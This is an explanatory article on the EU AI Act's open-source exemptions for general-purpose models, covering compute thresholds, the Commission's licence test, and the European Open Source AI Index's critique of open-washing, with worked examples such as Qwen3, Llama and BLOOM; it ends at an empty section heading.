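# Open-source exemptions in the EU AI Act and the European Open Source AI Index's critique of them

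## What the AI Act requires of open-source models

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has applied in stages since. It requires developers of large, versatile AI models, such as those underneath chatbots and coding assistants, to document what they have built, but relieves them of part of that work if they release the model as open source. For ordinary software, it is fairly settled that "open source" means anyone may read, run, change and share the code. The term's meaning is disputed for AI models because a developer can release the finished model but withhold the data and methods that produced it. The dispute affects which models qualify for lighter duties and raises the question of who decides.

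Andreas Liesenfeld, Mark Dingemanse and their colleagues at Radboud University run the European Open Source AI Index, a public database that grades how open AI models are, feature by feature. They argue that the Act's test relies too much on the licence and so rewards open-washing, claiming the credit or legal benefit of openness while withholding what others need to scrutinise the model.

### Models, providers and weights

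The duties fall on the provider of a general-purpose AI model. Under the legal definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, such a model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and can be built into many different products. Because this definition is open to interpretation, the European Commission, the EU's executive, included a rule of thumb in its guidelines of 18 July 2025 on the scope of these duties. The Commission's questions and answers on the guidelines give the threshold as 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps) of training compute, for models that can generate language, images or video. The threshold is only indicative, since a model above it may be too narrow to qualify and one below it may be general enough.

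A provider is the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, "whether for payment or free of charge", according to the definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Developers are not exempt merely because they charge nothing or are based outside the EU, and the Commission counts offering a model for download as placing it on the market, just as it does paid access. Most people who adapt someone else's model do not become providers, which matters for open models because they are released for others to modify. The Commission treats adapters as providers only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original, and even then they only have to document their own changes.

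People who download a model mainly get its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model outputs. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, regardless of what its developer discloses about the data and training. Many of the models that journalists and companies call open source are open-weight, and some are open in no other way.

### Five duties, three of them waived

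Article 53(1) gives every provider four duties. Under point (a), as published on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the provider must keep technical documentation of the model and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. The documentation covers the architecture (how the weights combine), the training process, the data, the computing resources and the energy consumed. Point (b) requires a second set of documents for companies that build the model into their own products. These must cover what the model can and cannot do, how to integrate it, and what kind of data went into it, and the provider must offer them without waiting for a request.

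Point (c) requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including detecting and respecting rightholders' opt-outs from text and data mining. Point (d) requires a public summary of the content used for training, based on a template from the AI Office. Article 54 requires providers established outside the EU to appoint, by written mandate, an authorised representative in the EU before they place a model on the market, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* sets out.

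The open-source exemption in Articles 53(2) and 54(6) covers models that are released under a free and open-source licence and whose weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless the model poses systemic risk.

| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities, Article 53(1)(a) | Waived | Applies |
| Documentation for downstream companies, Article 53(1)(b) | Waived | Applies |
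| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Applies | Applies |
| Training-data summary, Article 53(1)(d) | Applies | Applies |
| EU representative, for non-EU providers, Article 54 | Waived | Applies |
| Risk management and security, Article 55 | Does not arise | Applies |

The exemption waives two sets of documents that would not have been public anyway. The technical file goes to regulators who ask for it, and the integration documents go to downstream companies. The public therefore loses nothing directly, but regulators and downstream companies lose any information in those documents that they can't get from the published model. The Commission justifies the exemption by saying that open models support research and innovation and provide transparency "through their open nature". How far that holds depends on what a provider must publish to qualify, which is the subject of most of the dispute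 with the European Open Source AI Index.

The provider initially decides whether it qualifies for the exemption. Article 53 creates no application procedure or certificate, so a provider that believes it qualifies simply does not prepare the documents. Article 53(3) still requires it to cooperate with the authorities as necessary, and the AI Office may disagree with its assessment. National regulators cannot overrule the AI Office on this, because the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models, as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) restates. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can overrule the Commission and interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them.

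### A separate rule for open-source systems

Article 2(12) also mentions free and open-source licences and is easy to confuse with the exemption, but it concerns AI systems rather than models. The European Commission explains in its general questions and answers on the Act that a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. For example, the weights of a language model are a model, and they become part of a system when someone builds a chatbot application around them.

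Article 2(12) exempts openly licensed AI systems from the whole Act, with some exceptions, whereas Article 53(2) only removes some paperwork for models. According to Practice Source's *The AI Act has been published in the EU Official Journal*, the Act still applies if the system is placed on the market or put into service as a high-risk system, or if it falls under the prohibited practices of Article 5 or the transparency rules of Article 50. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates credit among high-risk uses. Article 50 covers chatbots, whose users must be told that they are not talking to a person, and deepfakes, which must be labelled. Article 2(12) therefore does little for an open-source chatbot, but it fully exempts an open-source spam filter.

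A system's open-source licence does not exempt the model inside it, so a developer who publishes both has to check separately whether each qualifies for an exemption. Article 25(4) requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the maker needs. It exempts suppliers who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, but expressly excludes general-purpose AI models from that exemption.

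### Where openness stops counting

Open-source models lose the exemption if they are classed as posing systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. The statutory definition, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks from high-impact capabilities whose effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large can spread widely through the products built on a model. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model falls into the category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model because its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, so an open model well below the compute threshold can lose the exemption.

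The presumption rests on one number, which outsiders can estimate if the developer publishes two figures. For a standard language model:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are roughly the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments it trains on. Processing one token uses each weight in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Working back through the network to find how each weight should change takes about four more operations per weight.

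Meta reported that its Llama 3.1 405B model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. Swiss public research institutions reported 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens for the larger version of their Apertus model, which gives about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under two thirds of the threshold. Apertus can therefore claim the exemption if its licence and published information meet the conditions. No licence would make Llama 3.1 405B eligible unless Meta persuades the Commission that the model does not belong in the category.

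By the same formula, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. But size alone is a poor guide, because many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and only that fraction enters the calculation. A model with a trillion parameters, 30 billion of them active at a time, would need only 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP for the same 15 trillion tokens. The formula can also underestimate compute, since the Act counts cumulative training compute and the formula, applied to the main training run, leaves out later rounds of training.

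The exemption applies mostly to models trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. Models below that range usually have no duties to be exempted from, and models above it do not qualify. The range covers many models, but the most powerful open ones may well fall outside it.

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page describes the 10^25 threshold, above which open models lose the exemption, as under review. Article 51(3) lets the Commission change it by delegated act, without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months, and that the Commission had made no commitment. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25. Raising the threshold would restore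 the exemption to some open models, unless the Commission designated them individually.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the systemic-risk threshold, or of learning that it will, so the duty can begin before training has finished. The provider may contest the classification in the same notification. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, it must show that, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, the model does not present systemic risks. The extra duties still apply from the moment the model meets the threshold until the Commission informs the provider that its argument has succeeded. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can request reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

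Article 55 sets out those extra duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to provoke unwanted behaviour), and must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. It must also track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against attack. These duties apply in full to open releases, though some suit them poorly. Protecting weights against theft serves little purpose once they are published, and a provider can see little of what happens on machines it does not run, which makes incidents hard to track. The provider must also meet the three duties that the open-source exemption would otherwise waive.

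### Dates, and the 2026 amendment

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them, including fines, began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This longer period covers Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, but not Apertus, which came out in September 2025 and had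 to comply from its release.

The EU amended the Act after the duties began to apply but before enforcement started. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, dates from 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. It amends Articles 50 and 56 but leaves Articles 51 to 55 unchanged. The open-source exemption, the compute threshold and the 2 August 2025 start date for the duties remain as adopted in 2024.

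The most closely related change is to Article 56(6), which covers codes of practice, voluntary documents that providers can use to show compliance. The Commission can no longer approve a code by a formal implementing act. It assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes the result, and providers may rely on a code it finds adequate.

The amendment affects open-source systems more than open-source models. It postpones the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so the high-risk exception to Article 2(12) has little practical force yet. It also adds to Article 5 a ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, which has applied since 2 December 2026. The ban covers openly licensed image generators because Article 2(12) never exempted prohibited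 practices. If users bypass a system's safeguards, the legislators expect the provider to take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and they cite open-source releases as an example.

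## The Commission's test: a free licence and published weights

Section 4 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) covers the open-source exemption in 21 numbered paragraphs. The first four (72 to 75) explain the exemption's scope and the reasons for it. The rest set conditions on the licence, what the provider may charge for, and what it must publish.

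### Why open models have fewer duties

The Commission takes its reasons from recital 102, one of the introductory paragraphs in which the legislators explained the Act's articles. Recitals impose no duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles that do.

One reason for the exemptions is that open models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth in the EU. A university department or a small company can download a model's weights, adapt them to its own language or trade, and release the result without negotiating with anyone. The original developer often earns nothing from this. If it had to maintain a file for regulators and pay a representative in the EU, it might decide not to publish the model, or to block European downloads. The people who build on its work would probably lose more than the developer would.

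The other reason is that an open release already supplies much of what the waived documents would contain. A company that buys access to a closed model over the internet cannot look inside it and largely has to trust the provider's description. A company that has the weights can inspect the architecture, run the model on its own data, measure how often it fails, and keep the same version for as long as it likes. Written documentation adds less for that company. The overlap is considerable, judging by the contents of the waived documents as the European Commission lists them in its questions and answers:

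| Content of the waived documents | What an exempt provider must publish anyway |
|---|---|
| Capabilities and limitations | All of it, as usage information |
| Architecture, parameters, types of input and output | All of it |
| Instructions, infrastructure and tools for integration | All of it, as usage information |
| Type, origin and selection of training data | Part of it, in the training-data summary |
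| Training and testing process, evaluation results | None of it |
| Computing resources and energy consumption | None of it |

Outsiders can replace some of the missing test results by testing the model themselves, but they cannot work out the training process or the energy consumption from the weights.

The legislators dealt with this gap by stipulating in recital 102 that openly licensed models "should be considered to ensure high levels of transparency and openness" if their weights, architecture and usage information are public. Regulators therefore do not have to assess how transparent each open model is, and the Commission could hardly add such an assessment through non-binding guidelines. The objection that three published items are too few applies mainly to the Act itself.

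In paragraph 75, the Commission accepts that an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the provider complied with copyright law, so the copyright policy and the training-data summary remain compulsory. This is consistent with the logic of the exemption, which excuses a provider from describing what others can mostly see for themselves.

### What the licence must allow

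The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. If any of these rights is missing, the European Commission does not regard the licence as free and open-source, whatever the provider calls it.

Access means that anyone can obtain the model without payment or other restrictions. The provider may take reasonable safety and security measures, such as verifying users' identities, as long as it does not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin.

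The right to use the model requires the provider to guarantee that it will not rely on its intellectual property rights to restrict what people do with the model or to charge them for it. Paragraph 80 allows only two kinds of condition, that users credit the provider and that they distribute the model and anything derived from it under the same or comparable terms. The second, known as "share-alike" or "copyleft", is common in open-source software.

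Modification means anyone may alter the model freely. Distribution means they may pass on the original or their own version, usually if they name the author and keep the copyright notice. They may sell their version under proprietary terms unless the original licence contains a share-alike condition.

Paragraph 83 gives examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- limits to non-commercial or research use
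- bans on redistributing the model or its components
- restrictions that begin once a product has a certain number of users
- a requirement to obtain a separate commercial licence for particular uses

These examples exclude a good many models that their developers advertise as open. On licensing, at least, the Commission's test is fairly demanding.

### What counts as payment

A provider can formally grant all four rights and still make money from access to the model. Recital 103 excludes such models from the exemption, and the European Commission interprets this exclusion broadly in paragraphs 85 to 89. A model does not qualify if the provider charges for it, offers it free to academics but makes businesses pay, requires users to buy support or maintenance to get access, or makes it work only with a paid service. It also does not qualify if the provider hosts it exclusively on its own website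 and charges for entry or shows visitors paid advertisements.

Providers can still sell optional support, extra tools or a premium version with more advanced features, so long as the open model remains free and usable without them. The Commission also disregards monetisation in transactions between microenterprises, which under EU rules have fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million.

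Under paragraph 87, the Commission treats it like a charge if people must let someone process their personal data in order to access, use, modify or redistribute the model. The only exception is processing that serves exclusively the security of the model and brings no commercial or financial gain. Recital 103 also allows the use of personal data to improve compatibility or interoperability. The Commission doesn't explain why it left out those two purposes.

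### What the provider must publish

Under paragraph 91, the provider must publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information in a form clear and specific enough for others to use, modify and distribute the model. The usage information must cover at least the model's input and output types, capabilities and limitations. It should also include whatever people need to build the model into a product, such as instructions, tools and infrastructure requirements.

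The list includes neither the training data nor the training code. inno3's *Open source and AI*, a commentary by a French open-source consultancy, calls the Act's definition "minimalist" because it guarantees neither access to the data nor a practical way to replicate the model. That description is fair, since people can adapt a model by training its published weights further, which is what the Commission means by modification, but they cannot repeat the original training from the weights alone.

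The duty to publish a training-data summary does not change this. The summary describes the data without releasing it, and publishing one is a separate duty, not one of the Commission's conditions for the exemption. A provider that published a poor summary would breach Article 53(1)(d), but nothing in section 4 suggests that it would also lose its exemption from the other duties.

### Three licences under the test

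The examples below use real licences to show how the conditions work together. The results are interpretations of the guidelines and do not bind any regulator or court. The Commission says that each case needs its own assessment.

In 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released its Qwen3 language models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, and published the weights but not the training data. The licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the work, including commercially, if they pass on the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they have changed. A release like this easily meets the Commission's conditions on the licence.

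Publishing the weights alone is not enough, because the architecture and usage information must be public too. Providers usually add a configuration file, which specifies the architecture, and a model card, a short document on what the model does and how to run it. The provider qualifies if the card covers capabilities, limitations and integration. Instructions for loading the files do not meet paragraph 92 on their own, though the provider could quickly add the missing information. Apart from the training-data summary and the copyright policy, the provider does not have to explain how it made the model.

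**A Llama model with a monthly-user threshold.** Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 lets most people use, modify and share the models free of charge. But a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the models must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. Paragraph 83 lists user thresholds among the terms that disqualify a licence, so Meta's licence fails the test even though only a handful of companies are that large. If Meta charged for the separate licence, that would also count as monetisation.

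Unlike the largest Llama 3.1 model, the version with 8 billion parameters is far below the systemic-risk threshold, so its exemption depends only on the licence, and Meta would have to prepare the documents that Alibaba can skip. inno3 also cites Llama as an example of open-washing because of the restrictive clauses in its licence, so the Commission's test gives the result here that critics of open-washing would want.

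Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, lets providers require a login and contact details before anyone can download the files. Even if the licence is Apache 2.0 and the download is free, whether the provider qualifies for the exemption then depends on why it wants the details. A provider that checks identities solely to protect the model against attack probably qualifies, but one whose sales staff use the addresses to find customers does not. A university that collects names only to show a funder how many people use its model would seem to fail too, since counting users is not a security purpose. All three might use the same form, so an outsider could not tell from the download page which of them qualifies.

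The guidelines are also inconsistent about screening users. Paragraph 79 accepts user verification for "safety and security", whereas paragraph 87 accepts personal data processing only for the security of the model. A provider that screens users to keep its model away from weapons developers satisfies paragraph 79 but fails a literal reading of paragraph 87, because the screening protects the public more than the model. A literal reading would also rule out many ordinary downloads, because web servers process visitors' IP addresses, which can be personal data under EU law. The Commission is unlikely to have intended that, and recital 103 supports a narrower reading, since it does not treat making a model available through an open repository as monetisation in itself. The guidelines also don't address what happens if somebody lawfully uploads a second copy elsewhere without user verification.

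### BLOOM and the two rules on restricted uses

BLOOM is a language model with 176 billion parameters that BigScience, an international research collaboration, released in 2022. BigScience trained it on about 366 billion tokens, or roughly 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP by the formula for training compute. That makes BLOOM a general-purpose model but leaves it far below the threshold for presuming systemic risk. BigScience disclosed a great deal about its data and methods, but it released the model under a Responsible AI Licence, which permits free use, modification and redistribution except for a list of forbidden purposes. BLOOM's list includes giving medical advice and producing information for law enforcement, immigration or asylum procedures. Anyone who passes the model on must impose the same prohibitions.

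Under paragraph 80, a licence should allow use "without any restrictions" apart from attribution and share-alike terms. BLOOM fails this test because its licence bans using the model for medical advice.

BLOOM might pass under paragraph 84. The European Commission says there that a licence must "generally" permit use for any purpose, but may contain specific safety terms for applications or domains where use would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The terms must be proportionate to the risk and rest on objective, non-discriminatory criteria that do not unfairly target particular categories of users.

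Lawyers would normally reconcile the two paragraphs by treating the specific rule as an exception to the general one, and the Commission probably meant this. BLOOM's prohibitions would then need checking one by one. Asylum decisions affect fundamental rights, but a total ban could also stop a charity from using the model to help applicants with their paperwork. The medical ban applies even to a clinic where a doctor reviews every answer. Both clauses address a real danger but also forbid a good deal of harmless use, so their proportionality is doubtful. Since the licence as a whole has to qualify, BLOOM could lose the exemption because of one excessive clause.

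On this reading, Alibaba has a safer claim to the exemption than BigScience, even though Alibaba withheld its training data and BigScience documented its own at length. The conditions cover only legal permissions and three published items, so BigScience's other disclosures don't count towards it.

Paragraph 84 may also be too lenient. Article 53(2) requires the licence to allow use and makes no exception for safety. Recital 102 refers to people who can "freely" use the model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, does not accept licences that forbid particular fields of use. A court that followed the Act's wording, or the established meaning of "open source", could reject the Commission's exception. A provider that had relied on the exception would then have been required to produce the documents all along.

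### How firm the Commission's reading is

Such a provider would have some protection, even though the guidelines bind neither providers nor courts. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, a 2005 cartel case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission limits its discretion when it publishes rules on how it will use that discretion. If it departs from those rules without good reason, it may breach general principles of EU law such as equal treatment and the protection of legitimate expectations. The Commission would therefore struggle to fine a provider for a safety clause that clearly satisfied paragraph 84. The harder disputes will concern clauses whose proportionality is debatable.

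Such a dispute may start with a company that builds on a model. If a provider claims the exemption and refuses to supply documentation the company needs, the company can submit a reasoned complaint to the AI Office under Article 89(2). According to Mätzler, the AI Office has since opened a reporting channel for these companies, along with tools for complaints and whistleblowers. A provider fined by the Commission could challenge the decision in the EU courts, which would then have to decide what counts as a free and open-source licence.

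The Commission does not appear to have revised the guidelines since July 2025. Its download page gives 18 July 2025 as the publication date, and the Swedish version, *Riktlinjer om omfattningen av skyldigheterna för leverantörer av AI-modeller för allmänna ändamål* (2025), still showed that date in late August 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown's bulletin *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another, but it describes the same compute threshold and open-source conditions, so a dating error is more likely than a new version.

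The Commission has promised to review the text when practical experience, enforcement or court judgments make that necessary, and it may amend or withdraw the text. At least one passage, paragraph 99, already needs correcting because it still refers to the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by implementing act, a power the legislators removed in July 2026.

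## The index authors' case: judge openness from evidence on many features

Under the Commission's test, Alibaba has a safer claim to the exemption for Qwen3 than BigScience has for BLOOM, although BigScience disclosed far more. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse of Radboud University warned of this kind of result before the Act was final.

They had been collecting evidence since July 2023, when they launched Opening Up ChatGPT, a public table of how open various chatbot models were. It soon covered more than 50 models from over 25 developers, according to Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025). Their February 2025 post introduced its successor, the European Open Source AI Index, which added search filters and written guides. According to the index's website, Radboud's Centre of Language and Speech Technology hosts it, and a small team of academics and volunteers maintains it. The university's Centre for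 Language Studies and the Dutch Research Council support it. Despite its name, the index has no official role under the Act.

### Why the licence is not enough

In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) argue that once the law gives open-source models lighter duties, the label is worth money and companies have a reason to lobby over what it means. If the licence alone decides who gets the label, lobbyists have only one definition to influence.

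A company may not even need to lobby, because it can put an approved licence on the weights and withhold everything else. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse reasonably call the weights the most inscrutable part of a model, since a file of several billion numbers does not show which books or websites the model learned from. People who download the weights can run and adapt the model, but they cannot check whether the developer trained it on pirated novels or on the test questions used to produce its advertised results.

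The authors also describe how companies get public credit for openness. A typical release in 2023 and 2024 came with a blog post that used the words "open source" and included a table of test scores, but it had no peer-reviewed paper and little technical detail. Newspapers and magazines then repeated the label, as *Wired* and *Fortune* did for Meta's Llama 3.

The authors see a precedent in fair-trade coffee. The movement began as an effort to get farmers better terms, and within a decade Starbucks and Nestlé were using the label in their marketing. The authors cite the sociologist Daniel Jaffee, who found that companies take over such movements mainly by weakening their standards. They expect companies to take over "open source" in the same way if a licence alone is enough to qualify for the label.

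The prediction has been half right so far. The Commission has stayed strict about the licence itself, but a developer with a proper licence can still get the exemption without explaining how it trained the model, which was what most worried the authors.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse also argue that open-washing deprives projects that are more open of attention and funding. They offer less evidence for this. They noticed that some small developers had stopped building their own models and were adapting Meta's or Mistral's instead, but free access to good weights would explain that just as well.

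They propose treating openness as composite, because a model has many parts that a developer can disclose or withhold, and as graded, because a developer can disclose each part to a different degree. They ask lawmakers to encourage and regulate the disclosure of training data, which they consider the most neglected part. Regulators could set a cutoff on a graded score above which a model counts as open, and the AI Office could build its templates from the same list of features. They place "meaningful openness" somewhere between total disclosure, which they do not demand of every developer, and what they call the homeopathic kind, in which a company shares only the weights.

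### Fourteen features and three grades

The 2024 framework has 14 features, and an assessor grades each one open, partial or closed. Only information from the developer counts, and each judgement links to the public evidence for it. Anyone can propose a grade through the project's online repository, where someone with expertise in the field reviews it before it appears.

Several features come in pairs because developers usually train a chatbot in two stages. The first produces a base model, trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. In the second, called instruction tuning, the developer trains the model further on sample requests and good answers so that it behaves like an assistant. A developer may share information about only one of these stages.

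The authors demonstrate the method on BloomZ (the instruction-tuned version of BLOOM) and Meta's Llama 2, two models that their developers called open source.

| Feature | BloomZ | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Covers training, tuning and running the model | Only scripts for running the model |
| Base model data | Documented in great detail | "A new mix" of public data, not identified |
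| Base model weights | Free to download | Available after signing a consent form |
| Instruction-tuning data | A named, documented collection | Undisclosed, apart from its size and general nature |
| Instruction-tuned weights | Free to download | Available on request |
| Code documentation | Good and actively maintained | None |
| Architecture | Several papers and a code repository | Less detail, scattered over websites and a preprint |
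| Preprint (a paper posted before peer review) | Several, detailed on data and tuning | One, vague on both |
| Peer-reviewed paper | Several | None known |
| Model card | Covers architecture and evaluation, with links to more | Minimal, with nothing on training data |
| Datasheet (a standard account of how the data was collected) | Yes | None |
| Software package | None | None |
| API (access for other programs over the internet) | Through a service called Petals | Behind a sign-up form |
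| Licence | Apache 2.0 for code, Responsible AI Licence for weights | Meta's own licence |

One of BloomZ's peer-reviewed papers estimates the carbon footprint of training BLOOM, so BigScience went beyond what the Act requires of an exempt provider. Dingemanse (2024) later repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 and again concluded that Meta's model was "at best open weights".

The pair illustrates the method well but the Act's faults poorly, because Llama 2's licence has the same user threshold as Llama 3.1's and would also fail the Commission's test. On licences, the 2024 framework was more lenient than the Commission. It gave full marks to Responsible AI Licences such as BLOOM's, on the ground that restrictions on use can prevent harm.

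The index has since become much stricter. Under the criteria in the European Open Source AI Index's *Main database of generative AI systems*, a project gets full marks only if licences approved by the Open Source Initiative cover all of it, including the data and the training code. A project with an approved licence on the weights alone gets a partial grade.

The number of features has also changed. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld counted 15 when they launched the index, though its own description of the method gives 14. Entries from 2026 have 12, omitting the software package and the API. These two were probably the least important features. In July 2025 the European Open Source AI Index reported that MusGO, a related index for music models, had ranked both as less essential than code, weights and documentation.

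### Turning grades into a score

An open feature scores 1, a partial one 0.5 and a closed one 0. If every feature counts equally, then

score = (open features + 0.5 × partial features) ÷ all features

A company might release a chatbot model with little besides its weights. Under the 2024 criteria, three of the model's features are open, namely the instruction-tuned weights, the unrestricted API and the licence. Four more are partly open: the architecture, the preprint, the model card and the base weights. The base weights count as only partly open because the criteria also require the training procedure. The other seven features, including both kinds of training data, are closed. The model therefore scores 3 + 4 × 0.5 = 5 points.

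| What counts | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 features equally | 5 ÷ 14 | 36% |
| The same, but the two data features count triple | 5 ÷ 18 | 28% |
| The licence only | 1 ÷ 1 | 100% |

The company has disclosed the same things in all three rows. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse regard the last rule as one of the best available methods of open-washing, and they found a similar effect among real models. Almost half of the text models in their survey looked open when judged by weights alone, but only a handful did when judged by instruction-tuning data.

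The index authors suggest that regulators could divide the scale into bands, like the EU's energy labels for fridges, or draw a single line between open and closed. Either approach would discard information. The authors chose equal weights for simplicity and say that other choices are possible. Equal weights have some odd effects. Publishing a peer-reviewed paper counts as much as releasing all of the base model's training data. A developer that withholds its code usually also loses the point for documenting it, so one decision lowers its score twice.

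### The rankings in 2024 and 2026

For the 2024 paper, the authors applied the framework to 40 text models and 6 image generators whose developers described them as open. OLMo Instruct from the American research institute Ai2, BloomZ, and AmberChat from a project called LLM360 ranked near the top. Roughly the bottom third of the text models offered weights and little else. Meta, Google, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral all ranked low. Most models in the bottom half came with only generic descriptions of their training data.

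Stable Diffusion stood out among the image generators because its developers had disclosed its training data. Outside researchers who examined that data found legal problems and deeply objectionable images. This is probably the authors' best evidence that disclosure allows scrutiny. It also helps explain why companies avoid disclosure, since the developers who disclosed their data got the bad publicity.

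The list is now about three times as long. The European Open Source AI Index's version of 27 August 2026 has 123 entries for text models, most of which cover a whole model family. YuLan-Mini, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence in China, is first, followed by Switzerland's Apertus, then BLOOMZ and OLMo. A year earlier OLMo was first. It also scored 89 to lead a separate openness index that the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched in December 2025. The order at the top evidently depends on the date and on what an index measures.

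The index scores models on a list of features and ranks BLOOMZ third and Alibaba's Qwen 118th. The Commission's test favours Qwen because it depends on the licence instead.

Lumo, a chatbot from the European privacy company Proton, ranks last. Proton claimed that Lumo was open, but Dingemanse (2025) found nothing open about it. Proton replied that Lumo was a service that used several open models, including a version of OLMo, and not a model itself. Dingemanse answered that Proton had published the code of its apps but not how Lumo chooses a model for each question, so users never know which one they are getting. That is a fair complaint about Proton's advertising, but Lumo's rank reveals little about open models, and Dingemanse conceded that Lumo might not belong in the index.

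Mistral Large 3, which the French company Mistral released in December 2025, is a better test. According to the April 2026 version of its entry in the European Open Source AI Index, the weights are available under Apache 2.0, with a model card mostly about how to run them. The assessors found no training code, preprint or datasheet, and no information on the training data. In August the model ranked 96th, although the entries from 90th to 101st appear to be tied, since they are in reverse alphabetical order.

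On the day of the release, Liesenfeld (2025) accused Mistral of open-washing by conflating open weights with open source. The charge is only partly fair. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) page calls the model "open-weight", and a few months earlier Dingemanse had credited Mistral with switching to that more precise term. But Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes a Mistral help page that refers to "the Open-Source models" in explaining that the company does not discuss its training datasets.

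If Mistral Large 3 is below the systemic-risk threshold, its licence and weights meet most of the conditions for the exemption. It has 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active at a time, so by the usual formula it would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 41 trillion training tokens. Without a token count, outsiders cannot tell whether it is below the threshold. The AI Office can ask Mistral, but a company that builds on the model has to rely on what Mistral says. The same question arises for its successor, Mistral Large 4, which is also open-weight and came out after the August ranking.

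### How reliable the grades are

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse acknowledge that their method is weakest on training data, the part they care about most. "We are only scraping the surface", they write. Even the most open developers in the 2024 survey described their data instead of sharing it, and often left out how they had cleaned, filtered and combined it. Some large models are also trained in such complicated ways that it is hard to establish what data was used at which stage.

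Blankvoort (2026), in *Assessing data transparency*, distinguishes four things a developer can disclose about training data: a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method, and the full dataset. The index currently accepts any one of them as satisfactory. A novelist who wants to know whether a company trained a model on her books needs the list of sources or the dataset itself. A description of the filtering would be nearly useless to her, but it could earn the model the same grade. Blankvoort, who works on the index, advises people to check for themselves whether a model's data is open enough for their purpose.

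Full publication is not always desirable either. If a dataset may contain images of child abuse, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse want experts to examine it privately first, but they do not accept such cases as an excuse for withholding everything.

The European Open Source AI Index also contains plain mistakes. In December 2025 it was still grading Mistral Large 3 partly on evidence about Mistral 7B, a far smaller model from 2023. The April 2026 entry fixed most of that, but the link meant to support its model-card grade leads to a model from another company, MiniMax. A small team with more than a hundred entries will make errors like these, and the public links at least let readers catch them. The errors would matter more if a company's legal duties depended on the score.

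Companies can also game a score. The authors expect them to argue that the features easiest to satisfy should weigh most, and describe their own chart of scoring methods as "a manual for lobbyists and the means to counter them". If the law set a cutoff, companies could also lobby for a lower one, say 35% instead of 50%, and the model in the example above would count as open. But they would have to argue in public for the lower figure or for lighter weights on particular features, and such changes are harder to pass off as technicalities than a vague definition is.

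### The authors' reading of the Act

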